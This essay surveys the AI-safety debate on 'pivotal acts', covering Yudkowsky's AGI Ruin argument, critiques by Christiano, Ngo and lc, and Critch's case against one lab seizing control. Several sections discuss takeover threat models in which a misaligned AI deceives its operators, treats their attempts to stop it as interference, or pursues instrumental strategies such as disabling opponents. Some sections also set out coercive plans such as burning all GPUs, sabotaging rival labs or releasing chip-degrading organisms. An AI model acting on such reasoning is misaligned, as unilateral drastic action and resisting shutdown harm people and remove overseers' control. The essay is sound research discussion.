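# Pivotal acts in AI safety and which of them are safe under human oversight

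## The idea of a pivotal act and the reasons given for needing one

A pivotal act is an action that resolves the danger from advanced artificial intelligence in humanity's favour, or makes a good outcome far more likely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described the term in 2015 on Arbital, a wiki about mathematics and AI. People who use it usually have in mind something done with a very capable AI, because they doubt that humans could manage it alone. An AI capable of such an act is plausibly also capable of destroying the world, and Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that no act avoids this problem. Since then, companies have come to train their models on many short tasks and sell them as tools that people direct and check. The pseudonymous writer lc, in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, holds that this widens the range of safe acts. Whether an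 AI that people supervise could carry out a pivotal act is still an open question, which depends on whether the act would change the outcome and whether people could oversee the AI while it worked.

### The race

MIRI's *The Problem* describes the leading AI companies' stated goal as AI general enough to do anything a human can do, including theoretical physics and social life. Such a system is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people or better. People disagree about exactly which systems qualify. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and in January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, was arguing with people who thought that an existing model, Claude Opus 4.5, met that definition. A superintelligence is an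 AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work.

Alignment means getting an AI to pursue what its developers intend. Yudkowsky sets a low bar for success. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons for expecting AGI to kill everyone, he says he would accept a powerful AGI that completes some pivotal engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks current methods won't achieve even that.

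Even if one company aligns its AGI, or declines to build anything dangerous, others are still building AI. Yudkowsky argues that the chips that run AI are everywhere and that researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms, so AGI comes within reach of weaker and weaker actors. He guesses that two years after the first actor gains the ability to destroy the world, five more will have it. If all the big actors held back together, they would only delay the danger, unless hardware and software progress stopped completely worldwide. He points out that a sponge is perfectly safe, but building one does not prevent a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later. On this view, an aligned AGI used only for, say, medical research would be harmless but would not stop the rival either.

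Yudkowsky doesn't explain how he arrived at five actors or two years, but the short gap between competitors has held up well. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also starts from "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". Amodei runs Anthropic, one of those actors. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

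But the race premise also requires at least one follower to build an AI that is both misaligned and powerful enough to kill everyone, and the gap between release dates doesn't show whether any will. Amodei thinks a careful company can change how its rivals build, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks its recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice persuaded them to join, and he reports that after a few such messages those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. That may well be true, but it is one executive's account of his own recruiting. The effect would also have to reach the least careful developer in the field for the premise to fail, because a single exception can kill everyone.

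### A guarded definition

In Arbital's *Pivotal act*, Yudkowsky defines the term as actions that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". The billion-year figure excludes actions whose benefits fade over time. Nobody can forecast that far, so the working definition further down the page is easier to apply. It covers good events that "decisively settle a win, or drastically increase the probability of a win."

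Until late 2021, the word "pivotal" covered disasters as well as rescues, so a misaligned AI taking over the universe counted as a pivotal event. This made some ordinary questions nearly useless. If someone asked for the easiest pivotal event, "build a misaligned superintelligence" was a fair answer, since wrecking the world is presumably much easier than securing it. Researchers often needed a term for only the good events, so the usage changed. A pivotal act is now always good, its bad counterpart is an existential catastrophe, and "astronomically significant event" covers both. Older discussions may use "pivotal" in the broader sense.

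Yudkowsky also calls the term "guarded", meaning that he expects people to stretch it and asks them not to. He imagines a funder who is worried about AI wiping out humanity and offers grants for "AI safety". A paper on robotic trucks putting drivers out of work is much easier to finish than a paper on controlling something smarter than its author, so an applicant argues that the trucking paper concerns the survival of the species. The argument is that unemployment slows economic growth, slow growth makes countries more hostile to each other, and hostile countries will find it harder to prevent an AI arms race. Any of these links might hold, but growth and international friendliness have many other causes, and truck drivers' jobs contribute very little. Yudkowsky calls this bait-and-switch, because the applicant wins attention with a catastrophe that would affect everything directly, then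 delivers work that makes a small contribution to something with many other inputs. He is equally unimpressed by an AI that can only prove theorems, because mathematics also has many other inputs.

People stretched the term anyway. In *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, Raymond Arnold (2022) says he found people using it for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. He thinks most people learned it from context and never read the page. He recalls first hearing it discussed in 2020, and then much more often after MIRI released a series of conversations about AI risk in 2021. One commenter on the post blamed the name, which people can easily reuse because it sounds like ordinary dramatic English, and suggested something like "gigayear benefit" instead.

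### The deck of cards

Yudkowsky illustrates what the definition leaves out by comparing AI development to dealing cards from a deck. An ace is a superintelligence, red if it is good for humanity and black if it is not. The other cards, which greatly outnumber the aces, are lesser systems such as chess programs, stock-market traders and voice assistants. The dealing continues until an ace turns up, or some other card that stops the deal. Companies may well want voice assistants more than they want AGI, but a voice assistant does not stop the deal.

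The mathematics behind the comparison is short. Suppose the deck contains *r* red aces and *b* black ones in random order, and nothing else can stop the deal. The chance that the first ace is red is then

*r* / (*r* + *b*).

This formula does not include the number of ordinary cards or the speed of dealing. Removing a hundred ordinary cards or dealing 1% more slowly changes when the first ace arrives, but not its chance of being red. That is why Yudkowsky does not count a card that slows the deal by 1% as pivotal.

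Yudkowsky does call a card pivotal if it shifts the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red. That card changes the odds of a good ending from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81. A card that raises the share of red aces from 50% to 51% multiplies the odds by only about 1.04. Yudkowsky describes this second card as highly desirable but not pivotal. With eight billion people alive, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation.

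The comparison gives a test for any candidate act: if the act succeeded completely, what would the next developer, several months behind, build, and how likely would it be to end in disaster? The act is pivotal if it makes disaster very much less likely without depending on many other things also going right. Other benefits, however large, do not make an act pivotal if the danger stays about the same.

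This test is hard to apply to delay. A deck has a fixed composition, but in the world people can keep working on alignment during the deal, and their work may turn a black ace red. A slower deal can therefore matter, depending on what people do with the time. A commenter under Arnold's post points out that if a second plan will succeed provided humanity survives another six years, then a six-year delay is enough. Without such a plan, the delay has to last until the problem is solved. A 1% slowdown does badly by this standard, because it adds only about five weeks to a ten-year schedule, and an alignment plan is unlikely to need so little extra time.

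The comparison also leaves the threshold vague, because the definition doesn't set how many points, between one and eighty, a card must be worth to count as pivotal. Another commenter in the same thread would rather drop the term, because it artificially divides a continuous range of actions and encourages heroics. The commenter gives the example of a nuclear power plant. An armed team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting the plant down, but engineers get most of their safety from many layers of defence, each of which stops some failures from spreading. The card comparison gives this objection some support, since eighty one-point cards would together raise the share from 10% to 90%, just as the single eighty-point card does, yet none of them is pivotal under the definition.

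The reply in the thread is that AGI is a new kind of event with its own causes, that it destroys the world by default, and that no smooth process leads from 2022 to a good future without some major deliberate action. "Complex systems become safe gradually" is a rule of thumb, and we can't tell from the rule itself when it will fail. This reply is fair as far as it goes, but it depends heavily on the words "by default". Someone who believes that almost all outcomes are catastrophic needs an enormous intervention, while someone who puts the share at half can do a great deal with small ones, so they will disagree about how useful the concept is before they discuss any particular act. The most useful comment in the exchange for either camp, it seems to me, is that many plans that sound vaguely helpful would not avert the danger even if they were all combined, so somebody has to work out what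 they would achieve together.

### Uploads, cancer and world government

Yudkowsky's fullest example of a pivotal act on Arbital involves a "genie", an AI that carries out orders. Its builders have restricted it from modelling human minds in great detail, but it can design and deploy molecular nanotechnology. The operators tell it to build a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as little error as possible. It works out how to build the device without simulating whole brains as test cases. The operators then upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed.

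Fifty uploaded researchers running at 10,000 times normal speed would do 500,000 researcher-years of work in one calendar year. A field of 1,000 ordinary researchers would need five centuries to match that. If the nearest rival is six months behind, each upload has 5,000 years to work before the rival catches up, and the group has 250,000 researcher-years. Yudkowsky claims only "decades or centuries" of unrushed research, and each upload would live through a century in less than four days.

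That margin is large enough that the example can survive heavy discounting, which it needs because only the uploads' thinking speeds up. A two-month experiment on ordinary computers would take more than 1,600 years from each upload's perspective, so the group would have to rely on theory. Even with unlimited time, fifty people would also have a limited range of ideas. Yudkowsky grants that they might fail to solve alignment at all. He counts the act as pivotal because of how much it improves their chances. The fifty go from racing the rest of the world at equal speed to having practically unlimited time to check their work. They are also the only uploads in existence, where by default there would be none, so their contribution is not a small addition to the work of many others.

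Curing cancer is not a pivotal act. It would prevent an enormous amount of suffering, and Yudkowsky's comment on it is "good for you", but a developer six months behind would still train the same system, with the same chance that it is misaligned. Making a billion dollars on the stock market is not pivotal either, because although the money could pay for a good deal of safety research, that research has many other sources of funding.

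His entries on human intelligence show what he counts as pivotal. Enhancement that makes the best enhanced people significantly smarter than anyone alive is potentially pivotal. A widely used gene therapy that brings everyone up to the equivalent of an IQ of 120 is borderline, and an expensive treatment that adds five points, but works unreliably on people who are already very smart, is not pivotal. This ordering makes sense if progress on alignment depends mainly on the few most able researchers, but if it depends more on how well voters and officials handle AI, the gene therapy should rank higher.

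Yudkowsky also lists as borderline a unified world government with a powerful system for monitoring dangerous technologies. He does not explain why, but the test on the next developer suggests a reason. While the monitoring works, there is no next developer, and the government acts like a Joker that stops the deal. But Yudkowsky's premise is that the computing power needed for AGI keeps falling, so the inspectors have to catch smaller and smaller projects. If one slips past them or the government collapses, alignment may be no closer to being solved. A Joker that permanently keeps every ace off the table also removes the red ones, which is why he describes such a card as astronomically significant and "not necessarily good".

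### The least dangerous AI that would be enough

An AI that can invent a brain scanner is frightening to switch on for the first time, so Yudkowsky advises building as little of it as possible. Arbital's *Minimality principle* states that the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that prevents the AGIs after it from destroying the world six months later. It measures danger by the thinking the plan requires of the AI, which may have little to do with how risky the plan looks from outside. An AI that looks for strategies in every domain is more worrying than one that searches within a single domain. Its designers should therefore make the wide searches rare and visible, require permission for each, and have the operators validate the results before the AI goes any further. These measures are a form of human oversight, which Yudkowsky applies to the AI's internal reasoning as well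 as its actions.

Yudkowsky (2017) explains in *Limited AGI* that an AI with one bounded task may need only limited powers to complete it. It is also safer not to run a dangerous search at all than to rely on the search returning the right answer. But limiting an AI is harder than it sounds. More power and intelligence help with almost any goal, so designers would have to counter the pull towards them in many parts of the system. A general intelligence also has no separate modules for thinking about cars and planes that its makers could set to different levels, because its skill in both comes from the same general machinery.

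According to Yudkowsky, the central question for limited AI is which pivotal act can be done by an AI that is much safer to build because it does not do certain other things. Safety alone is easy to achieve. Google Maps is safe, and so is a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it, but neither can carry out a pivotal act. He observes that most of the interesting acts require general cognitive abilities. Even in the uploading example, the builders remove only one ability, the detailed modelling of human minds, and the AI can still build and deploy molecular nanotechnology.

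## The 2022 argument that no act is both safe and strong enough

In June 2022 Yudkowsky answered his own question about limited AI, writing in *AGI Ruin* that an AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to perform a pivotal act. He said people had looked for an act that such an AI could perform and failed, and he saw no need for an elaborate explanation, since "nothing like that exists." The argument is spread across points 4 to 7, 9 and 11 of a 43-point list that he describes as a set of rants, so readers have to put it in order before they can check it.

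### What "weak" describes

An AI is passively safe if it is too weak to cause a catastrophe even if it is misaligned. A chess program is passively safe, since the worst it can do is play badly. A weak pivotal act is one that a passively safe AI could carry out. A strong pivotal act requires an AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe if misaligned. "Weak" refers to the AI's power, so a weak pivotal act could still be violent, illegal or unpopular.

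Readers often confuse the two. *Is this a weak pivotal act* was posted as a question on the forum LessWrong by someone who had often seen the claim that there are no weak pivotal acts, but had never found an explanation of it. The poster wondered whether an act might fail to be weak simply because it was illegal. When a commenter gave the definition, the poster admitted having taken "weak" to mean something like politically respectable.

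An act can be politically drastic without needing a dangerous AI. If governments agreed to close every large data centre and sent their armies to enforce the agreement, soldiers and inspectors could do the work. Asking an AI to design its successor and make sure the successor is safe sounds like a routine technical task, but it may well take an AI that could kill everyone. Yudkowsky thinks every pivotal act he knows of is both strong and outside the Overton window, the range of policies that people in public life are willing to discuss. These are separate claims, and he could be right about only one of them.

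### Six premises

In order, the argument goes like this:

1. Within a few years of the first, several actors will be able to build an AI that can destroy the world (point 4).
2. A pivotal act has to stop all of them, including the unwilling ones (points 5 and 6).
3. If people could do that unaided, they could do it now, and they can't (point 7).
4. The act therefore needs an AI that can do things people can't do and aren't close to working out (point 7).
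5. An AI that capable is able to kill everyone, and if it were misaligned nobody could stop it, so it is not passively safe (points 7 and 9).
6. Nobody can prepare the AI for the act by letting it practise millions of times somewhere cheap and safe (point 11).

The first five premises rule out weak pivotal acts, and the sixth makes strong ones much harder to get right.

In *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, lc disputes the claim in point 4 that the world can't just decide not to build AGI. lc observes that the resources needed to train leading models have grown exponentially since 2022 and that making them takes the close cooperation of hundreds of thousands of people. Existing governments could therefore hold AI back for more than two years if they were serious. A commenter replies that point 4 already allows for such a delay. The two positions may be compatible, and Yudkowsky has since come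 to support a treaty.

Premise 2 explains why he rejects most proposals. When people suggest using AI for some particular safe-sounding purpose, he says that it nearly always either takes very powerful thinking or, more often, would not stop the next laboratory. His example of the second failure is setting GPT-4 loose on Twitter to give scientifically literate arguments about everything. He thought this would be "cool", but that a rival six months behind would carry on. If someone stopped that rival, an open-source group might destroy the world a year later.

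The argument depends mostly on premises 3 and 4. Yudkowsky had already put them to Richard Ngo, who works on AI governance, in chatroom conversations that MIRI organised in late 2021. He told Ngo that if the feat didn't require superintelligence, "we could go do that thing right now". *AGI Ruin* adds that people can't do it because the other developers don't want to be stopped and are roughly as capable as the people who would like to stop them. Anyone who proposes a weak act therefore has to explain why nobody has done it already if it is easy enough for a weak AI.

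There are at least two decent answers. One is that people often run out of hours before they run out of ability. Nobody has checked all of the world's important software for security holes, and the main obstacle is the sheer amount of it. A million copies of an AI no cleverer than a competent programmer could change that without doing a single thing that people can't do. (Rivals would have their million copies too, so the extra labour helps most with work that they have no reason to undo.)

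The other answer is that what people can do depends on the circumstances, especially political ones. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), eight members of the team gave their personal views on Yudkowsky's list, and one remarked that "extreme things can happen in global politics given sufficiently extreme circumstances". After a serious accident, governments might consider measures that none would have considered in 2022. Premise 4 follows from premise 3 only if people are limited by a lack of intelligence, and Yudkowsky asserts that more than he argues for it.

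Premise 5 comes from Yudkowsky's view of what makes an AI useful. According to MIRI's summary of the 2021 conversations, every pivotal act that looks workable to him needs a powerful process that "searches paths through time and selects high-scoring ones for output". He calls this consequentialism, a use of the word unrelated to the moral theory. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, compared such a plan to a laser that has to hit a small, distant target through fog and mirrors. The plan must include ways to refocus and redirect the beam whenever something interferes. Operators who try to shut down or redirect the AI are also interfering, so the builders need a plan that overcomes all other interference but still lets the operators intervene.

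*An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, a later restatement, argues that there is "no obvious way to avoid dangerous instrumental strategies" in an AGI that capable if it doesn't value human survival for its own sake. Instrumental strategies are steps that help with almost any goal, such as gathering resources or disabling opponents.

Yudkowsky therefore compares an AGI doing something pivotal to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its builders actively maintain the properties that keep it stable. lc calls this point a truism, and it does follow directly if pivotal acts require dangerous AI. One of the DeepMind researchers accepted it and added that people will probably also run unsafe AGIs that aren't doing anything pivotal.

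Premise 6 is about practice. A developer can let a model play millions of games of chess and adjust it after each one, because losing a game does almost no harm. Yudkowsky points out that a developer can't fail at a pivotal act a thousand times, if only because other people would notice. Ngo and Yudkowsky had discussed the same problem in a conversation they posted in February 2022, using the invention of nanotechnology as the example. Real tests are expensive and, in Yudkowsky's view, adequate simulations are impossibly expensive. Ngo suggested training a second, narrow system to help make the simulations. Yudkowsky answered that this system would need the same samples that were missing. Both the AI's skill and its good behaviour therefore have to extend far beyond anything it has practised.

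Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thought Yudkowsky had the wrong kind of AI in mind. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he predicted that early transformative systems would train on small tasks with quick feedback, and that large projects would then combine these abilities, at first with many humans involved. On this account, no one ever asks a model to go straight from safe exercises to building nanotechnology. lc considers the prediction very good and says it describes how companies train models in 2026. A commenter on lc's post still defends Yudkowsky, arguing that the question was whether anyone should trust an AGI to design and carry out a pivotal act, and that many short training runs don't answer it. I think Christiano has the stronger argument about where ability comes from. Whether to trust an AGI with a pivotal act is harder to settle, because nobody has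 tried one with a model trained this way.

The DeepMind researchers were divided on point 7, and even those who agreed with it attached conditions. One agreed provided that a pivotal act means a "discrete, powerful, gameboard-flipping action". Another agreed if the act must prevent any other AGI from coming into existence, and a third had caveats about cooperation. The dissenter suggested that there might be engineering solutions without much general-purpose agency, or solutions that don't involve deploying even a narrow AI. Much of the disagreement about weak acts is therefore about premise 2 and how completely one act has to stop everyone else.

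### "Burn all GPUs"

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs", the graphics processing units that companies use to train and run AI. He does not propose doing this. He says an AI would be needlessly difficult to align for the task, because whatever it built would have to hunt down chips all over a very complicated world.

He uses the example to indicate how much power a pivotal act takes, and calls it a "mild overestimate", meaning that a slightly less demanding act would work. If burning all GPUs were the least demanding act that would work, it would also be the correct one, and he couldn't honestly deny advocating it. The example also lets him discuss power without defending a real plan in public, because he can tell anyone who is outraged that he doesn't intend to do it.

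Yudkowsky uses the example of shutting down every GPU in the world to test ideas about alignment. When someone proposes a method, he asks how they would use it to align a system that could do this. He says many clever-sounding proposals fail immediately, because the system would either be far too weak for the job or no longer be easy to align.

Yudkowsky told Ngo in 2021 that he had another act in mind that would be easier to align and just as far outside the Overton window, but he didn't say what it was. Without knowing what that act is, nobody else can tell whether burning all GPUs overestimates the necessary power mildly or enormously. The uploading example on Arbital is a partial substitute, but it also relies on nanotechnology.

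Using "burn all GPUs" to gauge how powerful an AI must be also assumes that one group has to overpower all the others. Christiano notes that many of Yudkowsky's examples involve a laboratory gaining overwhelming hard power and using it for a fairly limited policy, such as restricting the supply of powerful computers. Governments can pass such restrictions without any superhuman AI. Christiano agrees that this would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he gives it much better odds than Yudkowsky gives human survival. If he is right, "burn all GPUs" greatly overstates how powerful the AI needs to be.

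### Two acts that look weak

A single weak pivotal act would refute Yudkowsky's claim, and LessWrong users have proposed some. In September 2024, in a question listed on the site's *Pivotal Acts* page, a user called doomyeser suggested organisms that would spread around the world and degrade the materials in computer chips. doomyeser thought Yudkowsky had confused burning all GPUs with burning only GPUs, since an act that destroyed a much wider class of things would also destroy the chips and would need much less precision. doomyeser stressed that they were not advocating this, since it would probably kill a lot of people, but counted it as weak because humanity as a whole would survive.

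The observation about precision is correct, because the more damage we accept, the less capable the AI has to be. But an act that wrecks industrial society and kills much of the population isn't pivotal under Arbital's definition, which requires a large positive difference. The survivors would also be no closer to solving alignment if they rebuilt.

The proposal isn't weak either. doomyeser calls the outcome weak, but the word should describe whatever designs the organism. Commenters pointed out that the design is well beyond what people can do, so it would take an AI that could engineer living things to spread everywhere, keep working in every environment and stay within their intended limits as they evolved. Such an AI could instead make an organism that kills people. The people releasing the organism would have to trust the AI about which kind they had, and they couldn't call it back.

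The other proposal, from *Is this a weak pivotal act*, is to build tiny machines that attack dangerous AGIs and leave everything else alone. This sounds much milder. The proposal even suggests that other AI laboratories would probably welcome the machines, because they could then build whatever they liked without worrying about safety.

The machines would have to tell a dangerous AGI from a harmless one, though, and a reliable way of doing that would solve a large part of the alignment problem. They would also have to copy themselves without errors, since a faulty copy might attack other things. Their designer would need to understand both problems far better than people do. It would also be building something that can get into any data centre on Earth and disable the computers there, including those of the designer's makers, along with any safeguards running on them. If the designer were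 misaligned, the result could easily be a catastrophe, so the act is strong.

Both proposals look safe on the assumption that the product will work as intended. A test for weakness should consider the worst thing the designer could deliver if it had the same abilities but a different goal.

Two failed forum posts don't show that no weak act exists. Yudkowsky's evidence is that people have searched and found nothing, and its strength depends on how good the search was. Christiano makes a similar objection about MIRI's failed attempt to find a coherent formula for corrigibility, an AI's disposition to accept correction. He regards that failure as weak evidence that corrigibility is unworkable, because society has put very little total effort into alignment and MIRI would fail at most of the problems that established research fields solve routinely.

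### Needed power and safe power

Yudkowsky's conclusion fits on one line, in notation that is not his own. Let *N*, the needed power, be the least capability that suffices for a pivotal act. Let *S*, the safe power, be the greatest capability at which a misaligned AI would still not cause a catastrophe. Then the claim is that

*N* > *S*.

*H* stands for what people can do unaided. Premise 3 puts *N* above *H*, so a weak pivotal act is possible only if *H* < *N* ≤ *S*. Yudkowsky doubts that *S* is higher than *H*. In 2021 he told Ngo that an AGI with the abilities of a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, but that he was more worried about one at Einstein's level. That puts *S* somewhere within the human range. Since humanity already has people at Einstein's level, *S* is then no higher than *H*, and no act can meet the condition.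 This would explain why he is so confident that no weak pivotal act exists, even though nobody has listed every candidate.

Soares ended the conversation posted in 2022 by naming two main disagreements between Ngo and Yudkowsky. One was whether AI systems acquire a "deep generality" that takes them quickly from "nonscary" to "scary", which mostly concerns *S*. The other was how easily politics or nonscary AI could end the period of danger, which concerns *N*. The inequality could turn out to be false in three main ways.

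**Oversight could make it safe to use more powerful AI.** An AI that would be catastrophic if left alone might do no great harm while people choose its tasks, check its work, approve its important actions and can stop it. If so, premise 5 is wrong to say that nobody could stop a misaligned AI of the necessary strength. The AI still wouldn't be passively safe, because supervision would be preventing the catastrophe rather than the AI's weakness. An advocate of oversight can therefore accept point 7 as Yudkowsky wrote it and still think it much less important than he does. The nuclear comparison fits this case fairly well, since countries run reactors even though they aren't passively safe either, but a reactor doesn't try to deceive its operators as a misaligned AI might.

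**Capability might not be one scale.** The inequality assumes that every AI can be ranked on a single scale from weak to strong. If an AI can be strong at some tasks and weak at others, it could be strong enough for the act and still bad at killing people, which would contradict the other half of premise 5. In a document that Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed in September 2021, Ngo pointed out that computers had mastered chess, Go and protein folding while remaining useless at nearly everything else. He expected this pattern to continue until AI was superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of scientific research.

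Ngo argued that intelligence has to be aimed at something. Chimpanzees have a fair amount of general intelligence, but they didn't evolve to apply it to science, so teaching them science is very hard. An AI that had only ever learned to answer questions might have almost as much trouble acting in the world, even if it answered as well as a person. Beth Barnes, who commented on the document, doubted this because predicting the world and influencing it seemed to her more alike than getting by in a chimpanzee society and doing science. Yudkowsky objected that an AI that only writes plans becomes an agent as soon as somebody connects its output to a motor.

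He does not think that all abilities arrive together. He told Ngo that he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, before the world ends. He argued that such a proof doesn't lead to a pivotal act, while designing nanomachinery does, and he thought it was no coincidence that the useful problem was also the harder and more dangerous one. He said that if anyone found a pivotal act that consisted entirely of machine-checkable proofs, it would immediately become the obvious line of research.

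Yudkowsky therefore accepts that an AI can, to some extent, have some abilities without others, but he sees no pivotal act that it could perform with only the safer ones. lc suggests looking for such an act among tasks such as pausing AI progress or producing an aligned AI that can align the next one, and argues that these require different skills from killing everybody. Yudkowsky doubts this mainly because of his point 8, that skills learned for one problem spread readily to others.

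**Dividing the work could lower the capability needed.** Premise 4 requires an AI that can do what people can't. But if people do some of a project's steps, no single AI has to be able to do the whole project. *N* is then the capability needed for the hardest step that people have to leave to an AI, in whichever plan makes *N* smallest.

Ngo relied on something like this when he argued that people would do whatever AI couldn't. The approach might fail if, as Yudkowsky thinks, research needs some very shallow steps, many medium ones and an occasional very deep one, because dividing the work doesn't make a deep step any shallower. Dividing it helps if people can take the deep steps themselves and leave the rest to AI, but not if the plan depends on an insight that no human will have. It may also be unsafe to divide the work among many copies of an AI, because a million copies may be dangerous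 together even if one is harmless.

Christiano applies the same idea to the act as a whole. Aligned AI systems could advance alignment research, demonstrate the risk convincingly, and use up the "free energy", or unclaimed resources and opportunities, that an unaligned AI might have used to grow. Each of these reduces the danger, and none has to be pivotal alone. Andrew Critch, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), quotes Yudkowsky's point 7 in full and says he believes it is correct. But he wants to reach a pivotal outcome through what he calls a distributed process, which he thinks would create safer relations between laboratories and militaries than one laboratory planning to do everything itself. The two views are compatible because point 7 rules out a single weak act, not a process with many participants. However, Critch's plan depends on the participants doing their parts,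 and Yudkowsky expects at least some of them to refuse.

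## The dispute over who should act: one developer or many institutions

Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that no passively safe AI can perform a pivotal act, and concludes that no single group should plan to perform one. He made this case in two posts in 2022. He wrote the first after meeting at least a dozen people who seriously believed that the first company with a safe AGI should use it to shut down every other AGI project by force. He uses "force" to mean hacking competitors and destroying their data, sending tiny robots to wreck their hardware, generating media campaigns to get them closed, or threatening them until they stop.

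### What the intention costs

Critch's main objection applies years before anyone has an AGI. A laboratory that plans to shut down its rivals has to hire people who will tolerate hostility towards the rest of the world. Other institutions will find such people hard to work with and will stop cooperating. As the laboratory grows, its staff will begin to distrust each other, because a new colleague with ordinary opinions looks like someone who might betray the plan. If they ever control a powerful technology, they will feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can stop them or prepare a defence. Employees change jobs, so rivals will hear about the plan, fear for their property and perhaps their lives, and take more risks to finish first.

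In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds that a laboratory's chief executive has reason to worry about employees who would break into a competitor's systems for the greater good. They may disagree with their employer about what the greater good is, and one of them might leave with the AGI on a thumb drive and use it against the company.

These are predictions about how organisations behave, and Critch offers no case histories. The prediction about racing is the easiest to examine on paper. The post *Claim* argues that credible plans for a pivotal act may drive a race, and models this as a game between two developers. The status quo is worth 0 to each developer and a catastrophe is worth −1. Building the first friendly AI is worth *u*₁, and having the other developer build it first is worth *u*₂, which is less than *u*₁ but better than a catastrophe. Whoever succeeds first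 immediately controls all other AI development.

To extend the game a little, suppose a developer can either race, with an even chance of finishing first, or step aside and let the other work carefully. Careful work produces a friendly AI with probability *p*, and a race lowers that probability to *q*. A selfish developer then does better by racing whenever

*q*(1 + (*u*₁ + *u*₂)/2) > *p*(1 + *u*₂).

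If *u*₁ = 1 and *u*₂ = 0, a rival's victory is no better than the status quo, and the developer will race even if racing cuts the chance of a friendly AI from 60% to 41%. If losing is nearly as good as winning, with *u*₂ = 0.8, the developer will accept a drop only to about 57%. A plan to take control of everyone else's AI makes losing much worse for rivals, so they become willing to take much larger risks.

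The game supports Critch's argument, but it also suggests that he may overstate how much the stated intention matters. Companies and countries that expect AGI to bring enormous wealth and military power already have a strong reason to build it first. A rival's plan for a pivotal act strengthens that reason.

One commenter on Critch's second post thought a laboratory's initial attitude would hardly matter, because an aligned AGI would talk the laboratory out of a bad pivotal act or into a good one, and competitors could foresee this. But most of the harms Critch describes happen before the laboratory has an aligned AGI, while it is hiring and its competitors are deciding how fast to go. The commenter also assumes an AGI with better judgement than its owners, which would be far more capable than a supervised tool.

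### The missing step

Critch agrees that if the first developer builds a safe AGI and doesn't stop other projects, one of them will probably build an AGI that kills everyone. He disagrees that the first developer should therefore use its AGI to destroy their hardware, because this follows only if nobody else will act. Before a company has AGI, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who didn't believe they were possible. Those outsiders can then start to regulate.

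He would like humanity to have emergency shutdown tools, such as devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, for use if an AGI escapes onto the internet or a reckless country builds one unsafely. But he objects to AGI developers planning to build them. An AGI that attacks other people's property, or even just designs the attack, might be deceiving its operators, and the plan would frighten competitors long before anyone carried it out.

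Yudkowsky replied that such shutdown tools sounded "obviously impossible in real life". He told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first, since that should be vastly simpler. (This research gives pathogens new abilities, such as spreading more easily.) His objection is fair, because although Critch has found a real gap in the argument, the idea that regulators would help also needs evidence. Even Christiano, who dislikes the idea of pivotal acts, writes in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that in 2019 he gave humanity even odds of rising to a challenge like this, and that COVID-19 lowered his confidence.

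### The "AI immune system"

Critch's second post distinguishes a pivotal outcome, a change in the world that puts humanity on a safer path, from the way people bring it about. His example is an "AI immune system" that combines a far more secure internet, including satellites and household devices, with a network of pulse emitters that physically shut down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents. Creating this system would be a pivotal act if one institution built it all and imposed it on everyone, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each did a part, such as designing the emitters or installing them in one country.

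Critch asks readers to assume for the sake of argument that the immune system would be enough. He claims that a process is safer than a single act because it can change the world gradually. He also thinks it is easier in one respect, since nobody has to staff a laboratory with people who think like villains or alarm everyone else by planning to change the world alone. He doesn't predict that humanity will carry out such a process.

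Yudkowsky replied by asking what "way more secure" meant, who would run the emitters, and how they would monitor every computer in the world. He also asked what violence they would use on countries that refused, and whether AI drones would kill leaders who opposed the plan. He had chosen "burn all GPUs" as his example to be frank about how scary such plans are. He said Critch's proposal might be less scary, but nobody could judge that until it was less vague.

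Other commenters tried to make it less vague. One, a hardware and software engineer, thought the network could be much harder to hack than people assume. The machines that inspect internet traffic would send a central computer only fixed-format alerts, and people would review each one before anything fired. Detection is a bigger problem than hacking. Another commenter pointed out that an imprecise detector will either shut down everybody's computers or let rogue AIs through, depending on how readily it fires. A precise one needs regular updates to recognise new kinds of AI, and a rogue AI could attack the people who write them. The engineer also suspected that the "pulse emitters" would in practice be missiles. If an American system detected a rogue AI in China, someone would have to decide whether to fire a missile into China.

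Yudkowsky is right that dividing a coercive job among many institutions doesn't stop it being coercive. When the alarm sounds, somebody's property gets destroyed, and a country that refuses to take part still has to be dealt with. But he doesn't show that the two kinds of coercion are equally bad. States that install emitters on their own territory, under their own laws, can argue about the rules, appoint inspectors and refuse, whereas nobody can refuse a laboratory's nanomachines. Critch shows that a pivotal outcome doesn't have to come from a single actor, and that planning to be that actor has drawbacks, but he doesn't describe a process that would work. Another commenter observed that it is at least clear why a world in which nobody else has the hardware to build AGI would be safe from AGI. Nobody in the thread offered a pivotal process with an equally clear result.

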